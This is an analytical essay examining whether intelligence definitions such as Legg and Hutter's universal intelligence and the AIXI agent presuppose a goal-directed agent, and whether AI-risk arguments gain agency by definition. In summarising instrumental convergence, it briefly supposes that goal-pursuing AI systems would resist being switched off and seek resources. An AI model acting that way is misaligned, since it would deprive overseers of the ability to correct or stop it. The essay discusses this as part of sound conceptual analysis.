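# Whether intelligence-based definitions of AI presuppose an agent acting in an environment

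## The charge against intelligence-based definitions of AI

Psychologists and computer scientists have proposed dozens of definitions of intelligence without settling on one. The best known in AI research is probably the one in *Universal Intelligence* (Legg and Hutter, 2007), which measures intelligence by how well an agent can "achieve goals in a wide range of environments". Humans do not appear in this definition, so it applies to a dog or a robot as easily as to a person. *What Is Intelligence in the Context of AGI?* (Bruiger, 2021) criticizes the definition but describes it as commonly accepted in AI.

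Legg and Hutter drew their definition from psychology. They compared ten definitions of human intelligence and found three recurring features: an individual dealing with an external environment or problem, a notion of success that implies some goal, and a strong emphasis on learning, which implies that the individual does not fully know the environment in advance. They then formalized their definition as universal intelligence, a system's expected total reward summed over all computable environments, with simpler environments given more weight. AIXI, an ideal agent that Hutter had described earlier and that no computer could run, has the highest possible score.

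The word "agent" is there before any of the mathematics. Legg and Hutter name three essential components of their definition, and the agent is one of them, next to environments and goals. Somebody who only wants to compare two learning programs has no reason to mind. The trouble starts when the same definition turns up near arguments about the danger of advanced AI, because those arguments depend on whether future systems will act in pursuit of goals. If "intelligent" already means "an agent that achieves goals", a sceptic may suspect that the conclusion went in at the start. Written out in full, the charge runs:

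1. The leading definitions of intelligence apply to an agent that acts in an environment for reward.
2. So to call a system intelligent in that sense is to call it such an agent.
3. So defining an agent as an intelligent entity is circular.
4. Arguments for AI risk need the system to be a goal-directed agent.
5. So those arguments obtain agency by definition and not by evidence.

No one seems to have published these five steps as a single argument. They combine criticisms that several writers made separately, and none of those writers is committed to all five.

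### The loop, the policy and the reward

Step 1 relies on the agent-environment loop from reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which programs learn by trial and error from a numerical signal. In this loop, the environment sends the agent a perception, the agent responds with an action, the environment sends another perception that may depend on that action, and so on. Each perception consists of an observation, such as the state of a game board, and a reward, which is a number for how good the agent's current situation is.

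To test how well a system achieves goals, the tester has to communicate a goal to it, and the reward serves this purpose. Building the goal into the system would limit it to that one goal, and explaining the goal in words would require a command of language that even a clever dog lacks. Legg and Hutter therefore borrowed the method of animal trainers, who reward the behaviour they want and leave the animal to work out what earns the treat. In a narrow sense the agent's goal is always to collect reward, but what it has to do to collect it changes with the environment.

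Mathematically, the agent is only a policy, a rule that takes the whole history and gives the next action or the probability of each possible action. Legg and Hutter illustrate this with a game in which someone tosses two 50-cent coins and the player guesses whether zero, one or two heads will come up. A correct guess wins both coins. With fair coins, "one" is right half the time, while "zero" and "two" are each right a quarter of the time, so the best policy is to always say "one", whatever happens. If the coins are biased so that each lands heads four times in five, "two" is right 64 per cent of the time, and a player who keeps count and switches to "two" will overtake one who always says "one". Both players are agents in this framework, and so is a program that prints the digits of a square root whatever it receives. Legg and Hutter stress that their framework leaves open how the agent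 or the environment works and "only describes their roles".

Ordinary things fit those roles. A thermostat receives a temperature and switches the heating on or off. A chess program receives a position and returns a move. A person at work takes in what she sees and hears, and responds with what she does and says. Rewards are not always as easy to identify. For the chess program, the reward can be 1 for a win and 0 for a loss. The thermostat has no input for reward, so whoever describes it as part of a loop has to add one, such as a number that rises as the room nears the set temperature. For the person, it is unclear what the reward would be, and her salary is unlikely to be all of it.

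### Two senses of "agent"

A thermostat, a chess program and a person are all agents in the minimal sense, because someone can say what counts as their input and what counts as their output. LessWrong's *Agent*, a wiki entry on an online forum about rationality and AI, gives Russell and Norvig's textbook definition of an agent as anything that one can view as perceiving its environment through sensors and acting on it through actuators. The words "can view as" make this definition very easy to meet. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy says that agents are virtually everywhere on a sufficiently broad reading of agency, but that philosophers usually mean something much narrower, the performance of intentional actions.

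A goal-directed agent is a system that pursues an objective by choosing actions based on where it expects them to lead. Joseph Carlsmith's report on power-seeking AI contains a similar condition, that the systems use models of the world to "make and execute plans, in pursuit of objectives". *Investigating the role of agency in AI x-risk* treats this condition as representative.

One way to tell the two senses apart is to ask whether a system would act differently if its actions had different effects. *Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory* (2025) borrows such a test from earlier work by Kenton and colleagues. It also observes that AI researchers set looser conditions for agency than students of human behaviour do. A system passes the test if it would change its policy once it became aware that its decisions affected the world differently. If an electrician wires a thermostat backwards, so that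 "on" cools the room, the thermostat still switches to "on" in the cold, and the room gets colder. It fails the test because its rule only links temperatures to switch positions, and nothing in it represents what the switch is for. A chess program that searches ahead would choose other moves under altered rules, provided someone gave it the new rules. A person in the miswired room would notice the cold without being told and call the electrician back.

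*Feedback is central to agency*, for example, uses an intermediate sense of "agent" that covers only devices whose behaviour depends on the consequences of their own behaviour. This excludes a car that follows a fixed list of turns along a known road, though the car still has outputs and so can count as an agent in the minimal sense. A contributor to the discussion of *Agency is not a natural kind* doubts that the many uses of the word refer to one concept, since a thing can be an agent in one sense but not in another. These differences matter to the charge because steps 1 to 3 can be read with almost any of these senses, but step 4 makes sense only with the goal-directed one.

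### Where the criticisms come from

Step 1 has the most support, some of it from people who don't object to the definitions. In *A Collection of Definitions of Intelligence* (2007), Legg and Hutter reviewed a much larger set of more than 70 definitions and again found that intelligence commonly appears as a property of an individual agent interacting with its environment. Chen (2026), in *On the universal definition of intelligence*, repeats that finding and adds that the idea has been popular among researchers for about twenty years. His review also covers IQ scores and predictive ability, so step 1 can apply only to the leading definitions.

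Definitions that rival Legg and Hutter's often still presuppose an agent. Wang defines intelligence by how a system adapts when its knowledge and resources are insufficient. Crosby and Shevlin (2020) call this definition "agent-centric" and suggest giving success at tasks a slightly larger role, which would bring it closer to reinforcement learning. *Intelligence Requires Grounding But Not Embodiment* (2026) goes further by including motivation among the four characteristics that together make up intelligence, alongside predicting signals, understanding causality and learning from experience. On that definition, a system without motivation is not fully intelligent, however well it predicts.

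*Open Ended Intelligence* (2015) is more critical, and treats the clean line between agent and environment as a strong assumption in itself. It also objects to the idea that the environment provides rewards. It argues that some states of the world are simply more favourable than others relative to the agent's goals, so the definition works only if the agent already has a clearly defined goal. This is close to step 2. For Legg and Hutter, the environment sets the goal, because it determines when the agent receives reward and therefore what the agent has to achieve.

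The question of whose goals count has caused confusion before. The philosophers Jebari and Lundborg quoted Legg and Hutter's definition as an agent's ability to achieve *its* goals, and *Reply to Jebari and Lundborg on Artificial Superintelligence* pointed out that the original has no "its". With the extra word, a rock whose goal was to behave like a rock would count as superintelligent. Without it, a system has to do well at a wide range of goals, whether or not any of them is its own. The reply still agrees with Jebari and Lundborg that it is "reasonable and indeed necessary to separate agency and intelligence", and expects that this will mean moving beyond Legg and Hutter's definition.

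K. Eric Drexler made the broadest complaint about conflating intelligence with agency. In the abstract of his 2019 report *Reframing Superintelligence*, he wrote that studies of superintelligence had typically posited a mind inside a rational, utility-directed agent, an abstraction that began as an idealised model of human decision makers. He proposed looking instead at AI systems as services that perform tasks. When he reviewed the report after large language models arrived, he still held that intelligence need not belong to any persistent entity situated in a world. He called his reframing an addition to concerns about dangerous agents, and thought superintelligent ones might emerge with relative ease.

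Fewer sources make the charge of circularity, the subject of step 3. The definitions would be circular if "agent" meant "an intelligent entity" and "intelligence" meant "an agent's ability to achieve goals". Chen, following the philosopher Rudolf Carnap, counts circularity among the faults that exact wording should prevent. Bruiger uses the word "circular" for a different mistake, which is to observe clever behaviour, name an inner capacity after it and then offer that capacity as the cause. Molière's doctor makes the same mistake when he explains a sleeping potion by its "dormitive principle".

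One can also argue from intelligence to agency without relying on a definition. According to LessWrong, Eliezer Yudkowsky argues that every intelligence must select correct beliefs from a far larger space of incorrect ones, and that this selecting already makes it an agent. Anyone who relies on this argument has to defend its premises rather than a definition, and one may doubt the step from selecting beliefs to pursuing goals in the world.

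Step 4 concerns two claims from Bostrom's *The Superintelligent Will* (2012). The orthogonality thesis holds that more or less any level of intelligence can go with more or less any final goal, so great intelligence doesn't guarantee decent aims. The instrumental convergence thesis holds that agents with very different final goals tend to pursue the same intermediate ones, such as survival and resources. A system trying to prove theorems and one trying to make paperclips would both do worse if someone switched them off, and both could use more computers. This inference applies only to systems that pursue some final goal, so it doesn't cover a system that merely answers questions about paperclips.

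In a later essay, *The Resource Frame* (revised January 2026), Drexler accepts the convergence argument on that condition and complains that many discussions omit the condition, which makes the argument seem to apply to any sufficiently intelligent system. He also finds the goal-achievement definition of intelligence too narrow, since writing insightful answers to prompts surely counts as intelligent. He comes closer than anyone else to making the whole charge, but he does not say that the definition caused the omission. Other writers on risk state the condition openly. AI Impacts' *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, for example, begins its outline of that case with the claim that superhuman systems are likely to be goal-directed, and gives reasons for it.

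### Stipulating, presupposing and hiding

Step 5 is the charge that an assumption has been smuggled in, but an assumption can enter an argument without being smuggled. Chen retells Carnap's example of the word "fish", which once covered more or less everything that lived in the sea, including whales. Zoologists replaced that notion with a narrower one that excludes whales. They were stipulating how they would use the word, and the sensible response to a stipulation is to ask whether it is useful. Carnap thought it makes no good sense to ask whether a definition of this kind is right or wrong.

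Suppose a harbour office reports the average weight of the fish in its bay and leaves out the whales without comment. The office presupposes the narrow meaning of "fish". The figure depends on that meaning, and a reader who knows the older one may misread it, but nobody has tried to prove anything with it. A writer hides the choice of meaning, by contrast, by announcing as a discovery about the sea that no fish suckles its young. The sentence is true and looks like the result of long observation, but it follows from the decision to stop calling whales fish. A reader who still has whales in mind mistakes a choice of words for a fact about animals.

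Legg and Hutter explicitly stipulate that their definition requires "some kind of goal". They consider whether an agent could be intelligent in an abstract sense with no objective to apply its intelligence to. They set this possibility aside because such intelligence would be unobservable and of no practical consequence, and confine themselves to "the concrete kind that interests us". An earlier paper, *A Formal Measure of Machine Intelligence*, contains much the same concession. The sharp boundary between agent and environment is closer to a presupposition, since the formal framework starts from it without argument.

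To support step 5, a critic needs an argument about risk in which the reader first accepts that a system is intelligent and is then led to conclude that it has aims of its own, with only the word "intelligent" as the reason. The reader may have taken "intelligent" to mean that the system solves hard problems.

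## How universal intelligence and AIXI are built on an agent acting for reward

Step 1 of the charge is that the leading definitions of intelligence apply to an agent that acts in an environment for reward. This is easy to check for universal intelligence because Legg and Hutter define it with an equation and give reasons for each part. Some parts require a system that acts, but others would work just as well in a measure of how well a system predicts.

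The goal-achieving agent in Legg and Hutter's definition comes partly from how they selected and read earlier definitions, and not only from what psychologists agree on. They grouped together the ten psychological definitions behind their own because these took, in their view, "a similar perspective", and they discussed other definitions separately. One of the others comes from a statement that 52 experts signed. The sentence they quote from it lists abilities such as reasoning, planning, abstract thought and quick learning, and mentions neither an environment nor a goal. Legg and Hutter reply that people need these abilities to achieve goals, so their own definition covers them implicitly, which may be right but is an interpretation.

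### Symbols, histories and policies

In Legg and Hutter's construction, the agent chooses its actions from a finite set of symbols, such as {left, right, up, down}. The environment sends the agent perceptions, each of which pairs an observation with a reward between 0 and 1. One of their examples has three possible perceptions: (cold, 0.0), (warm, 1.0) and (hot, 0.3). Warm therefore counts as better than hot, and hot as better than cold, even for a system that has no preference about temperature. The environment and the agent take turns, starting with the environment, and produce a history o₁r₁a₁o₂r₂a₂…, where o is an observation, r is a reward and a is an action.

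This step assumes that the system produces outputs and receives an evaluation of them. Legg and Hutter assume this because they want to measure the ability to learn. Most IQ tests are static, meaning that they consist of one-off problems, and someone who learns well but has little schooling may do badly on them. In a dynamic test, the tester responds to each attempt and watches how the person adapts. Such tests are expensive and the tester may be biased, but when the subject is a machine, a program can take over the tester's role, as it does in the loop.

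The theory in its standard form needs some reward, but the rewards can be very simple. In *On the Foundations of Universal Artificial Intelligence*, a doctoral thesis that Hutter co-supervised, Catt (2022) shows that an agent that learns by updating probabilities can learn just as well with two possible rewards as with many. He also finds situations in which two values cannot carry all the necessary information.

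A policy π is a set of conditional probabilities. For example, π(a₂ | o₁r₁a₁o₂r₂) is the probability of the second action after two perceptions and one earlier action. Legg and Hutter "do not want to restrict the agent in any way", so π may be random, may depend on the entire past, and may even be a function that no computer could calculate. The environment μ is also a set of conditional probabilities, which give the probability of the next observation and reward after any history.

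Hutter (2012), in *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence*, writes that a natural definition of a system is anything with an input and an output stream, "or equivalently an agent that acts and observes". This minimal sense of "agent" does not yet require the system to choose its outputs for their effects.

The Two Coins Game, with its guesses at the number of heads, shows how little the outputs need to do. With fair coins the best guess, "one", wins half the time and each of the others a quarter. (The formula that Legg and Hutter print for this environment contains a slip. After a guess of "zero" it gives each of the two losing outcomes a probability of 3/4, though 3/4 is the chance of both together.)

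The guess affects only whether the player gets paid, and the coins fall the same way whatever the player says. The only skill is estimating the odds, which a statistician could do just as well by watching the game without playing. The game has the form of an agent-environment loop, but its environment is passive, meaning that later observations do not depend on what the system outputs.

### Reward as the measure of success

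V measures how well a policy does in one environment. Legg and Hutter want more reward to count as more success, but they first have to decide how to compare early rewards with late ones. They imagine one agent that quickly finds a way to get 0.9 per cycle, and another that averages 0.2 while exploring for 80 cycles and then gets 1.0 per cycle. The first agent leads by about 90 to 36 in total reward after 100 cycles, but the second leads by 936 to about 900 after 1,000 cycles.

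Reinforcement learning usually deals with this by discounting, which means that a reward counts for less the further away it is. If each cycle of delay multiplies a reward by 0.95, a reward of 0.7 ten cycles away counts as about 0.42, and the agent effectively looks about 20 cycles ahead. Legg and Hutter reject this solution for their definition because any fixed horizon is too short for some task. Looking five moves ahead is enough for tic-tac-toe but not for chess. They also want a single definition, and a discount rate would give them a different one for every value of the rate. So they admit only environments whose total reward can never exceed 1, and define the value of a policy as its expected total reward:

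$$V_\mu^\pi = \mathbf{E}\left(\sum_{i=1}^{\infty} r_i\right) \le 1$$

The Two Coins Game breaks this limit because it pays a dollar for each correct guess, so the total can grow without bound. It would meet the limit if a correct guess paid 1/2 in the first round, 1/4 in the second, 1/8 in the third and so on. With fair coins, always guessing "one" would then have a value of 1/2, and always guessing "zero" a value of 1/4.

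V measures success only by reward. Legg and Hutter discuss the objection that the universe does not give agents rewards. They agree that reward is, strictly speaking, an interpretation of the state of the world, and that humans make this interpretation internally, as when someone feels pain on touching a hot stove. But if the interpretation took place inside the agent and the agent fully controlled it, a perfect agent could give itself the maximum reward forever. "A more accurate framework", they write, would have three parts: an agent, an environment, and a separate goal system that judges the state of the environment and rewards the agent accordingly. For convenience, they treat the goal system as part of the environment, which is sufficient for their purposes.

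In the Two Coins Game, V measures little more than forecasting. In the slide game, an agent does better by giving up an immediate reward for a larger one later. At the foot of a playground slide, the agent can rest or climb. Resting in cycle k gives a reward of 2^(−k−4). Climbing gives no reward, but in the next cycle the agent slides back down whatever it does, and sliding in cycle k gives a reward of 2^(−k). Over the first two cycles, an agent that rests twice receives 1/32 + 1/64 = 3/64, while one that climbs and then slides receives 0 + 1/4 = 16/64, more than five times as much.

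An agent that compares only the next reward stays at the bottom, because resting gives 1/32 and climbing gives 0. Legg and Hutter describe a simple learning agent of this kind, which keeps a table of the reward each action has produced. It takes a random action one time in ten, and climbs only when it does so by accident. Another agent adds up the next two expected rewards before it chooses, so it climbs on purpose. Resting forever gives a total reward of 1/16, while climbing at every opportunity gives 1/3.

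Here the agent's earlier action determines which reward it can get later. A good forecaster could predict that climbing leads to sliding and that sliding gives a high reward, but the prediction alone would bring no reward. Legg and Hutter want environments that respond to the agent for this reason, writing that to succeed in the real world one has to be "more than an insightful spectator". Their argument for dynamic tests does not require the agent to affect its environment. The Two Coins Game also gives feedback after every attempt, and a player can learn from it that the coins are biased, although the guesses don't affect how the coins land.

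### Computable environments and the preference for simple ones

This definition requires an agent to perform well in a wide range of environments. Legg and Hutter point out that if someone changed the rules of chess, Garry Kasparov would still be a formidable player, while Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, would be useless until people reprogrammed it. They therefore want to include as many environments as they can, but they leave out those that have no finite description, because no computer could run a test in them. They settle on the computable environments, those for which some program can calculate the probabilities. These environments can involve chance. For example, a very short program can calculate the odds for a thousand coin tosses, even though no program can predict the results.

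Restricting the test to computable environments assumes that the real world is computable, or nearly so. Legg and Hutter defend this assumption by arguing that standard physics contains no law that is incomputable in this sense. Whether they are right has no bearing on agency, because a test of prediction could be restricted in the same way for the same reason.

There are infinitely many computable environments, so a tester cannot weight them all equally. Legg and Hutter give more weight to simpler ones, following Occam's razor, the principle that one should prefer the simplest explanation that fits the evidence. For example, if an intelligence test asks how the sequence 2, 4, 6, 8 continues, the expected answer is 10, because adding 2 each time is the simplest rule that fits. The polynomial 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 also produces 2, 4, 6 and 8 for k = 1 to 4, but it continues with 58.

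They measure simplicity precisely with Kolmogorov complexity, K, the length in bits of the shortest program that produces a given object. A string of a trillion zeros is long but simple, because a short program can print it. An environment μ has weight 2^(−K(μ)), so one that needs a 10-bit program has weight 1/1024, and each extra bit halves the weight. The lengths depend somewhat on the programming language. Legg and Veness (2011), in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, give the example of Lisp, which is designed around lists and would put more weight on environments that are easy to describe with lists.

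Legg and Hutter also use Occam's razor to separate intelligence from luck. In one example, a stranger lays twenty ten-dollar notes on a table, points to each in turn and asks "Yes or no?" The player gets the note by answering "yes". By the thirteenth note any sensible person would say "yes", but the stranger plans to shoot the player for saying "yes" to that one. A less intelligent player who has not noticed the pattern may say "no" and survive. Legg and Hutter still call "yes" the intelligent answer, because it was the best choice given what the player knew. Although their measure is based on achievement, they want it to identify action based on well-founded expectations.

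Universal intelligence, Υ, is the weighted sum of a policy's values over the set E of all computable environments whose total reward stays within the limit:

$$\Upsilon(\pi) = \sum_{\mu \in E} 2^{-K(\mu)}\, V_\mu^\pi$$

Deep Blue would score very low, because chess is one environment with a small weight and it fails almost everywhere else. The sum includes environments like the slide game, where the agent has to act with later rewards in mind, and passive ones like the adjusted Two Coins Game, where it only has to guess well. A system therefore earns part of its score by prediction alone. Nobody can calculate exactly how large that part is, because no program can compute K for every environment.

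In a practical version of the measure, Legg and Veness generated random programs in a language of eight symbols plus one for random numbers, and used each program as an environment. The program received the agent's actions as input and returned a reward and an observation. They discarded programs without instructions for reading input or writing output. A program that never reads the actions gives every agent the same reward, so it can't be used to distinguish good agents from bad ones. The Two Coins Game would pass this filter, since its program has to read the guess to determine the reward. So the actions must be able to affect the reward, but they don't have to change anything else in the environment.

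### How AIXI works and why it comes first

AIXI is the policy with the highest universal intelligence. Hutter writes a simple version of it in one line, which gives the action in cycle k for an agent whose last cycle is m:

$$a_k := \arg\max_{a_k}\sum_{o_k r_k}\cdots\max_{a_m}\sum_{o_m r_m}\,[\,r_k+\cdots+r_m\,]\sum_{q\,:\,U(q,\,a_1\ldots a_m)\,=\,o_1r_1\ldots o_mr_m}2^{-\ell(q)}$$

The formula is easiest to read from the right.

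- **Prediction.** Each q is a program that might be running the environment, U is a universal computer that runs it, and ℓ(q) is its length in bits. For a given series of actions, the last sum adds up the weights of all programs that would have produced the perceptions so far and would go on to produce a particular future. Short programs count for more. A program that contradicts the history drops out, and this is how AIXI learns. With no actions to feed in, this part would be Solomonoff induction, an ideal method of prediction.
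- **Reward.** The square bracket adds up the rewards from the present cycle to the last. It is the only part of the formula that makes one future better than another.
- **Planning.** The alternating "max" and "Σ" signs work backwards from the last cycle. AIXI finds the best last action for each situation it might then be in, averages over the perceptions that could lead there, finds the best action before that, and so on back to the present. A chess program looks ahead in a similar way, except that it considers an opponent's replies where AIXI averages over chance. The "arg max" at the front returns the action that comes out best.

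Suppose AIXI faces the slide game with two cycles left and has ruled out every program except the right one, so each average has only one term. Resting twice gives 3/64, resting and then climbing gives 2/64, and climbing and then sliding gives 16/64, so AIXI climbs. Without the bracket and the "max" signs, the formula would still assign probabilities to what happens after each series of actions, but it would give no basis for preferring climbing to resting.

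An example with only two environments helps explain why AIXI gets the highest score. In the first, going left is always rewarded and going right never is. The shortest program for this environment has 3 bits, so its weight is 1/8. In the second, only going right is rewarded, and the shortest program has 5 bits, so its weight is 1/32. A correct move earns a reward of 1/2 in the first cycle, 1/4 in the second and so on, for a total of at most 1.

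| Policy | Value where left pays | Value where right pays | Weighted score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always go left | 1 | 0 | 8/64 |
| Always go right | 0 | 1 | 2/64 |
| Start right, switch if unpaid | 1/2 | 1 | 6/64 |
| Start left, switch if unpaid | 1 | 1/2 | 9/64 |

No policy can beat 9/64, because the agent has to make its first move without evidence and left has the larger weight. AIXI's formula, limited to these two programs, produces this policy. It starts with left, and if no reward comes, it rules out the program that would have given one and goes right from then on. Υ adds up a policy's expected rewards, weighted by simplicity, and AIXI chooses its actions to maximize the same sum. *A Model-Free Universal AI* (2026) puts this more compactly by blending all the environments into a single weighted mixture and defining AIXI as the optimal policy in that mixture.

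In the environment where going right is rewarded, AIXI gets only 1/2, while a policy that always goes right gets 1. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) says more generally that AIXI does not get the most reward in every environment, but that no other agent can expect more on average under this weighting. It adds that AIXI is the upper bound of the measure "by definition".

The order in which Hutter and Legg developed the theory explains this fit. Hutter first described AIXI and an "intelligence order relation", which ranks agents and which he constructed to reflect AIXI's equations. Legg and Hutter then derived Υ from this ranking, and they call the connection "not coincidental". *Measuring Intelligence through Games* (Schaul, Togelius and Schmidhuber, 2011) calls Υ a "dual" of the AIXI framework and states that AIXI achieves the highest score "per definition".

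There is nothing wrong with building a measure this way, just as there is nothing wrong with a rating of chess skill that puts a perfect chess player at the top. But AIXI's rank is not evidence about what intelligent systems are like. "The most intelligent possible system maximises reward" is true by definition under this measure, just as "no fish suckles its young" is true under the zoologists' definition of "fish". Presenting it as a discovery about intelligence would be open to the objection in step 5.

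### The stated reasons for requiring goals and actions

Researchers working on universal intelligence mostly state their assumptions. Legg and Hutter openly set aside idle intelligence, the kind with no objective, as unobservable and of no practical consequence. Schaul and colleagues argue similarly that an agent must act if anyone is to measure its intelligence, because only actions can be evaluated objectively, unlike internal processes such as awareness. They allow that intelligence in the broad sense may be partly "contemplative", and they call it debatable whether intelligence requires goals at all. They assume a reward because they cannot conceive of how to measure the intelligence of an agent without any goal-driven behaviour.

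This argument shows only that whatever is being tested must be an agent in the minimal sense, not that it must pursue anything. A tester needs outputs to judge and a standard to judge them by. When a pupil sits an exam, the pupil provides the answers, which count as actions here, and the examiner provides the standard. The examiner can mark the answers whether the pupil wants to pass or is only filling in the sheet to kill time.

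Legg and Hutter's own reason is also open to an objection from their paper. They defend using an incomputable measure by comparing intelligence with randomness. An infinite sequence is random if it contains no significant regularity, and nobody can check a sequence for every regularity. But if mathematicians defined randomness as passing some list of tests, someone could construct a regular sequence that passed them all. Legg and Hutter conclude that one should define the concept first and accept that tests for it will be imperfect. By that standard, it seems odd to exclude idle intelligence from the definition because nobody could observe it.

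Legg and Hutter have a partial answer. A better test might find the regularity hidden in the sequence, but a behavioural test has nothing to measure in a system that never responds to anything. They also say that the lack of practical consequences matters more to them. This reason concerns usefulness, and Carnap thought such reasons appropriate for choosing a definition. It will not persuade someone who wants to know what intelligence is, but Legg and Hutter limit their claim to the "concrete kind" that interests them.

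Legg and Hutter heard a different complaint when they presented the work at conferences. Many listeners felt that the definition was obviously right and that everybody already knew it, since it did little more than describe reinforcement learning. Legg and Hutter admit that if one already accepts reinforcement learning as the most general way to describe AI, "and not everybody does", the equation follows fairly directly after adding Occam's razor and some complexity theory. But they reply that nobody had put these pieces together before, and that they had argued at length that the result deserves the name "intelligence". Since the derivation starts from the reinforcement learning framework, a reader who rejects that framework has no reason to accept the equation.

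Schaul and colleagues wanted to test intelligence with games and looked for a definition of a game. The ones they found mention a player who makes an effort, engages in conflict or cares about the outcome. They write that using such a definition to test artificial intelligence would beg the question, which is the problem the charge describes. Their own definition replaces the player with "an agent" that can affect the outcome by taking actions, which weakens "agent" to something close to the minimal sense.

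An older argument, from Hutter (2005), is harder to defend. *Universal Artificial Intelligence* argues that nearly every familiar aspect of intelligence, including creativity, pattern recognition and language processing, "can be formulated as goal driven", or more strictly as the pursuit of a high score on a utility function, which assigns a number to each outcome. It concludes that it is "sufficient to study goal-driven AI". But the premise is only that one can describe these abilities in this way. One can describe a thermostat in the same way by supplying a number for it to maximise, and the description doesn't explain how the thermostat works. The conclusion may still be reasonable for somebody who wants a general mathematical framework, because a framework only has to be able to represent each ability. It doesn't follow that a system with these abilities has goals.

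Legg and Hutter also describe agents as pursuing goals, but their equation doesn't require this. In their introduction, a goal is an objective that the agent "actively pursues", and after the equation they say that it applies to any system that can receive and generate information "with view to achieving goals". In the equation, however, π is just a table of probabilities, and V can be calculated for a π that pursues nothing, including one that acts at random. Legg and Hutter say they do not care whether a high score comes from a clever algorithm or a gigantic table of prepared answers. Step 1 is therefore true of the equation if "agent" has its minimal meaning and "for reward" describes how the system is scored. In the goal-directed sense, it is true only of the text around the equation. What a high score shows about a system's goals is a separate question.

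None of this amounts to smuggling. A reader may find the stated reasons weak, but cannot complain of not having been told.

### How later work presents the framework

The current textbook, *An Introduction to Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Hutter, Quarel and Catt, 2024), also presents the theory as an account of what it means for an agent to act intelligently in an unknown environment. It describes AIXI as an optimal reinforcement learning agent and the theoretical gold standard for intelligent behaviour. The book also has a separate part on prediction.

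An adapted draft of the book's first chapter, which Catt included in his thesis, states an assumption and later omits it. The chapter says that good prediction is necessary for intelligence but not sufficient, adding in brackets that this is so "under how we define intelligence". It measures intelligence by the agent's actions, whereas prediction assumes that the predictions do not affect the environment. A few pages later it says, without this qualification, that "intelligence requires being able to act well". A reader who sees only the later sentence may take it for a fact about intelligence rather than a consequence of the chapter's definition.

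The same chapter promises to show that the theory covers any reasonable definition of intelligence, a much larger claim than Legg and Hutter's restriction to the concrete kind. This claim does not fit well with the words in brackets. If prediction falls short of intelligence only because of the chapter's definition, other people could define intelligence so that prediction is enough. The claim would then hold only if their definition were unreasonable, and the chapter gives no argument that it is.

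*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) describes AIXI more narrowly, as a combination of Solomonoff induction and general reinforcement learning, and as a gold standard for single-agent reinforcement learning. This is not a claim about intelligence as such, so a reader can accept it without taking a position on step 1. *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025) examines a different assumption, that AIXI acts on its environment from outside, which raises the question of where the boundary between agent and environment lies.

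*A Model-Free Universal AI* departs from AIXI by introducing an agent that has no model of how the environment works. The agent directly predicts how much reward will follow an action, given the history so far. It relies more on prediction than AIXI does, but what it predicts is still the reward for acting.

*Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025) goes further and drops the general requirement for rewards. According to the paper, Hutter's theory had the agent maximize expected total reward because reinforcement learning looked promising at the time. Developers now train leading AI systems mostly by having them predict the next piece of text, although reinforcement learning remains important. The paper therefore replaces the sum of rewards with more general ways of assigning value to a history. Its agents still learn to pursue goals by exchanging actions and perceptions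 with an environment. The "for reward" in step 1 thus describes the standard version of the theory, and a more general version can drop it and still have an agent.

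## What a high intelligence score implies about a system's goals

According to step 2 of the charge, calling a system intelligent in this sense means calling it an agent that acts for reward. Every policy has a universal intelligence score, even if nobody can calculate it exactly, and Legg and Hutter allow a policy to be anything, including "a human pushing buttons on a keyboard". Having a score therefore shows only that someone has decided what counts as the system's input and output. That makes the system an agent in the minimal sense, but it doesn't show that the system is intelligent or acts for reward.

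People who call a system intelligent mean that its score is high. So step 2 depends on whether a system has to pursue the reward to score high.

### Knowledge and what a policy does with it

Suppose there are only two environments, with equal weight. In both, the system plays either 0 or 1 in every cycle. The first environment gives a reward of 2^(−k) in cycle k for playing 0 and nothing for playing 1. The second gives the same rewards with the actions swapped. A policy can collect at most 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + … = 1 in either environment. All the policies below start with 0, so the first reward reveals which environment they are in.

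| Policy | Total where 0 pays | Total where 1 pays | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seeker: repeats a paid action, drops an unpaid one | 1 | 1/2 | 0.75 |
| Constant player: always plays 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Coin flipper: plays at random after the first cycle | 3/4 | 1/4 | 0.5 |
| Avoider: drops a paid action, repeats an unpaid one | 1/2 | 0 | 0.25 |

Where 1 is rewarded, the seeker misses the first reward of 1/2 but collects all the later ones, which also add up to 1/2. Its average of 0.75 is the best any policy can achieve. Where 0 is rewarded, the avoider collects 1/2 by accident, then switches to 1 and receives nothing more.

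The seeker and the avoider learn the same thing at the same time. From the second cycle on, an observer could tell from either one which action is rewarded, because the seeker always takes it and the avoider never does. Yet the avoider scores only half as much as the coin flipper, which learns nothing. Υ measures both knowledge and the disposition to use it for reward, and a single score cannot separate them. For example, a policy could toss a coin once at the start to decide whether to behave like the seeker or the avoider for the rest of the game. From the second cycle on, it would know which action is rewarded, but its expected score would be 0.5, the same as the constant player's.

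Legg and Hutter acknowledge policies like the avoider when they call a system that acts at random the least intelligent, "at least among those that are not actively trying to perform badly". They also discuss a 1921 definition that equates intelligence with knowledge and the capacity for it. They reply that knowledge is not sufficient, and require that it "can be used effectively for some purpose". The avoider meets this condition as worded, since it would behave like the seeker and average 0.75 if somebody rewired its reward signal to swap reward and no reward. But Υ is stricter, because knowledge raises the score only if the policy uses it to collect reward.

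Alexander and Hutter (2021), in *Reward-Punishment Symmetric Universal Intelligence*, prove a general version of this point. They let rewards run from −1 to 1, so that environments can punish as well as reward. For each policy π they define a dual, π̄, which responds to every reward as π would respond to a punishment of the same size, and so applies the "same ingenuity" to collecting punishments. Each environment also has a mirror image in which all rewards have the opposite sign. What π gains in an environment, π̄ loses in its mirror image. If an environment and its mirror image always have equal weight, the whole score changes sign:

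$$\Upsilon(\bar{\pi}) = -\Upsilon(\pi)$$

Whether the weights are equal depends on the programming language used to measure complexity. Alexander and Hutter show how to adapt any such language to make them equal, given a suitable way of encoding histories. In the adapted language, every program must begin with a keyword that either keeps or reverses the sign of its rewards.

A policy that ignores rewards therefore scores exactly 0, because it is its own dual. Suppose the coins in the Two Coins Game are biased towards heads. A player who watches the coins but never looks at the winnings could still discover the bias and guess well. In the mirror image of the game, where a correct guess costs money, this player would keep guessing correctly and lose as much as it had won in the original. Similarly, a system that pursued its own goal with great skill would score 0 if the reward signal made no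 difference to its behaviour, just like a system that repeats one action forever.

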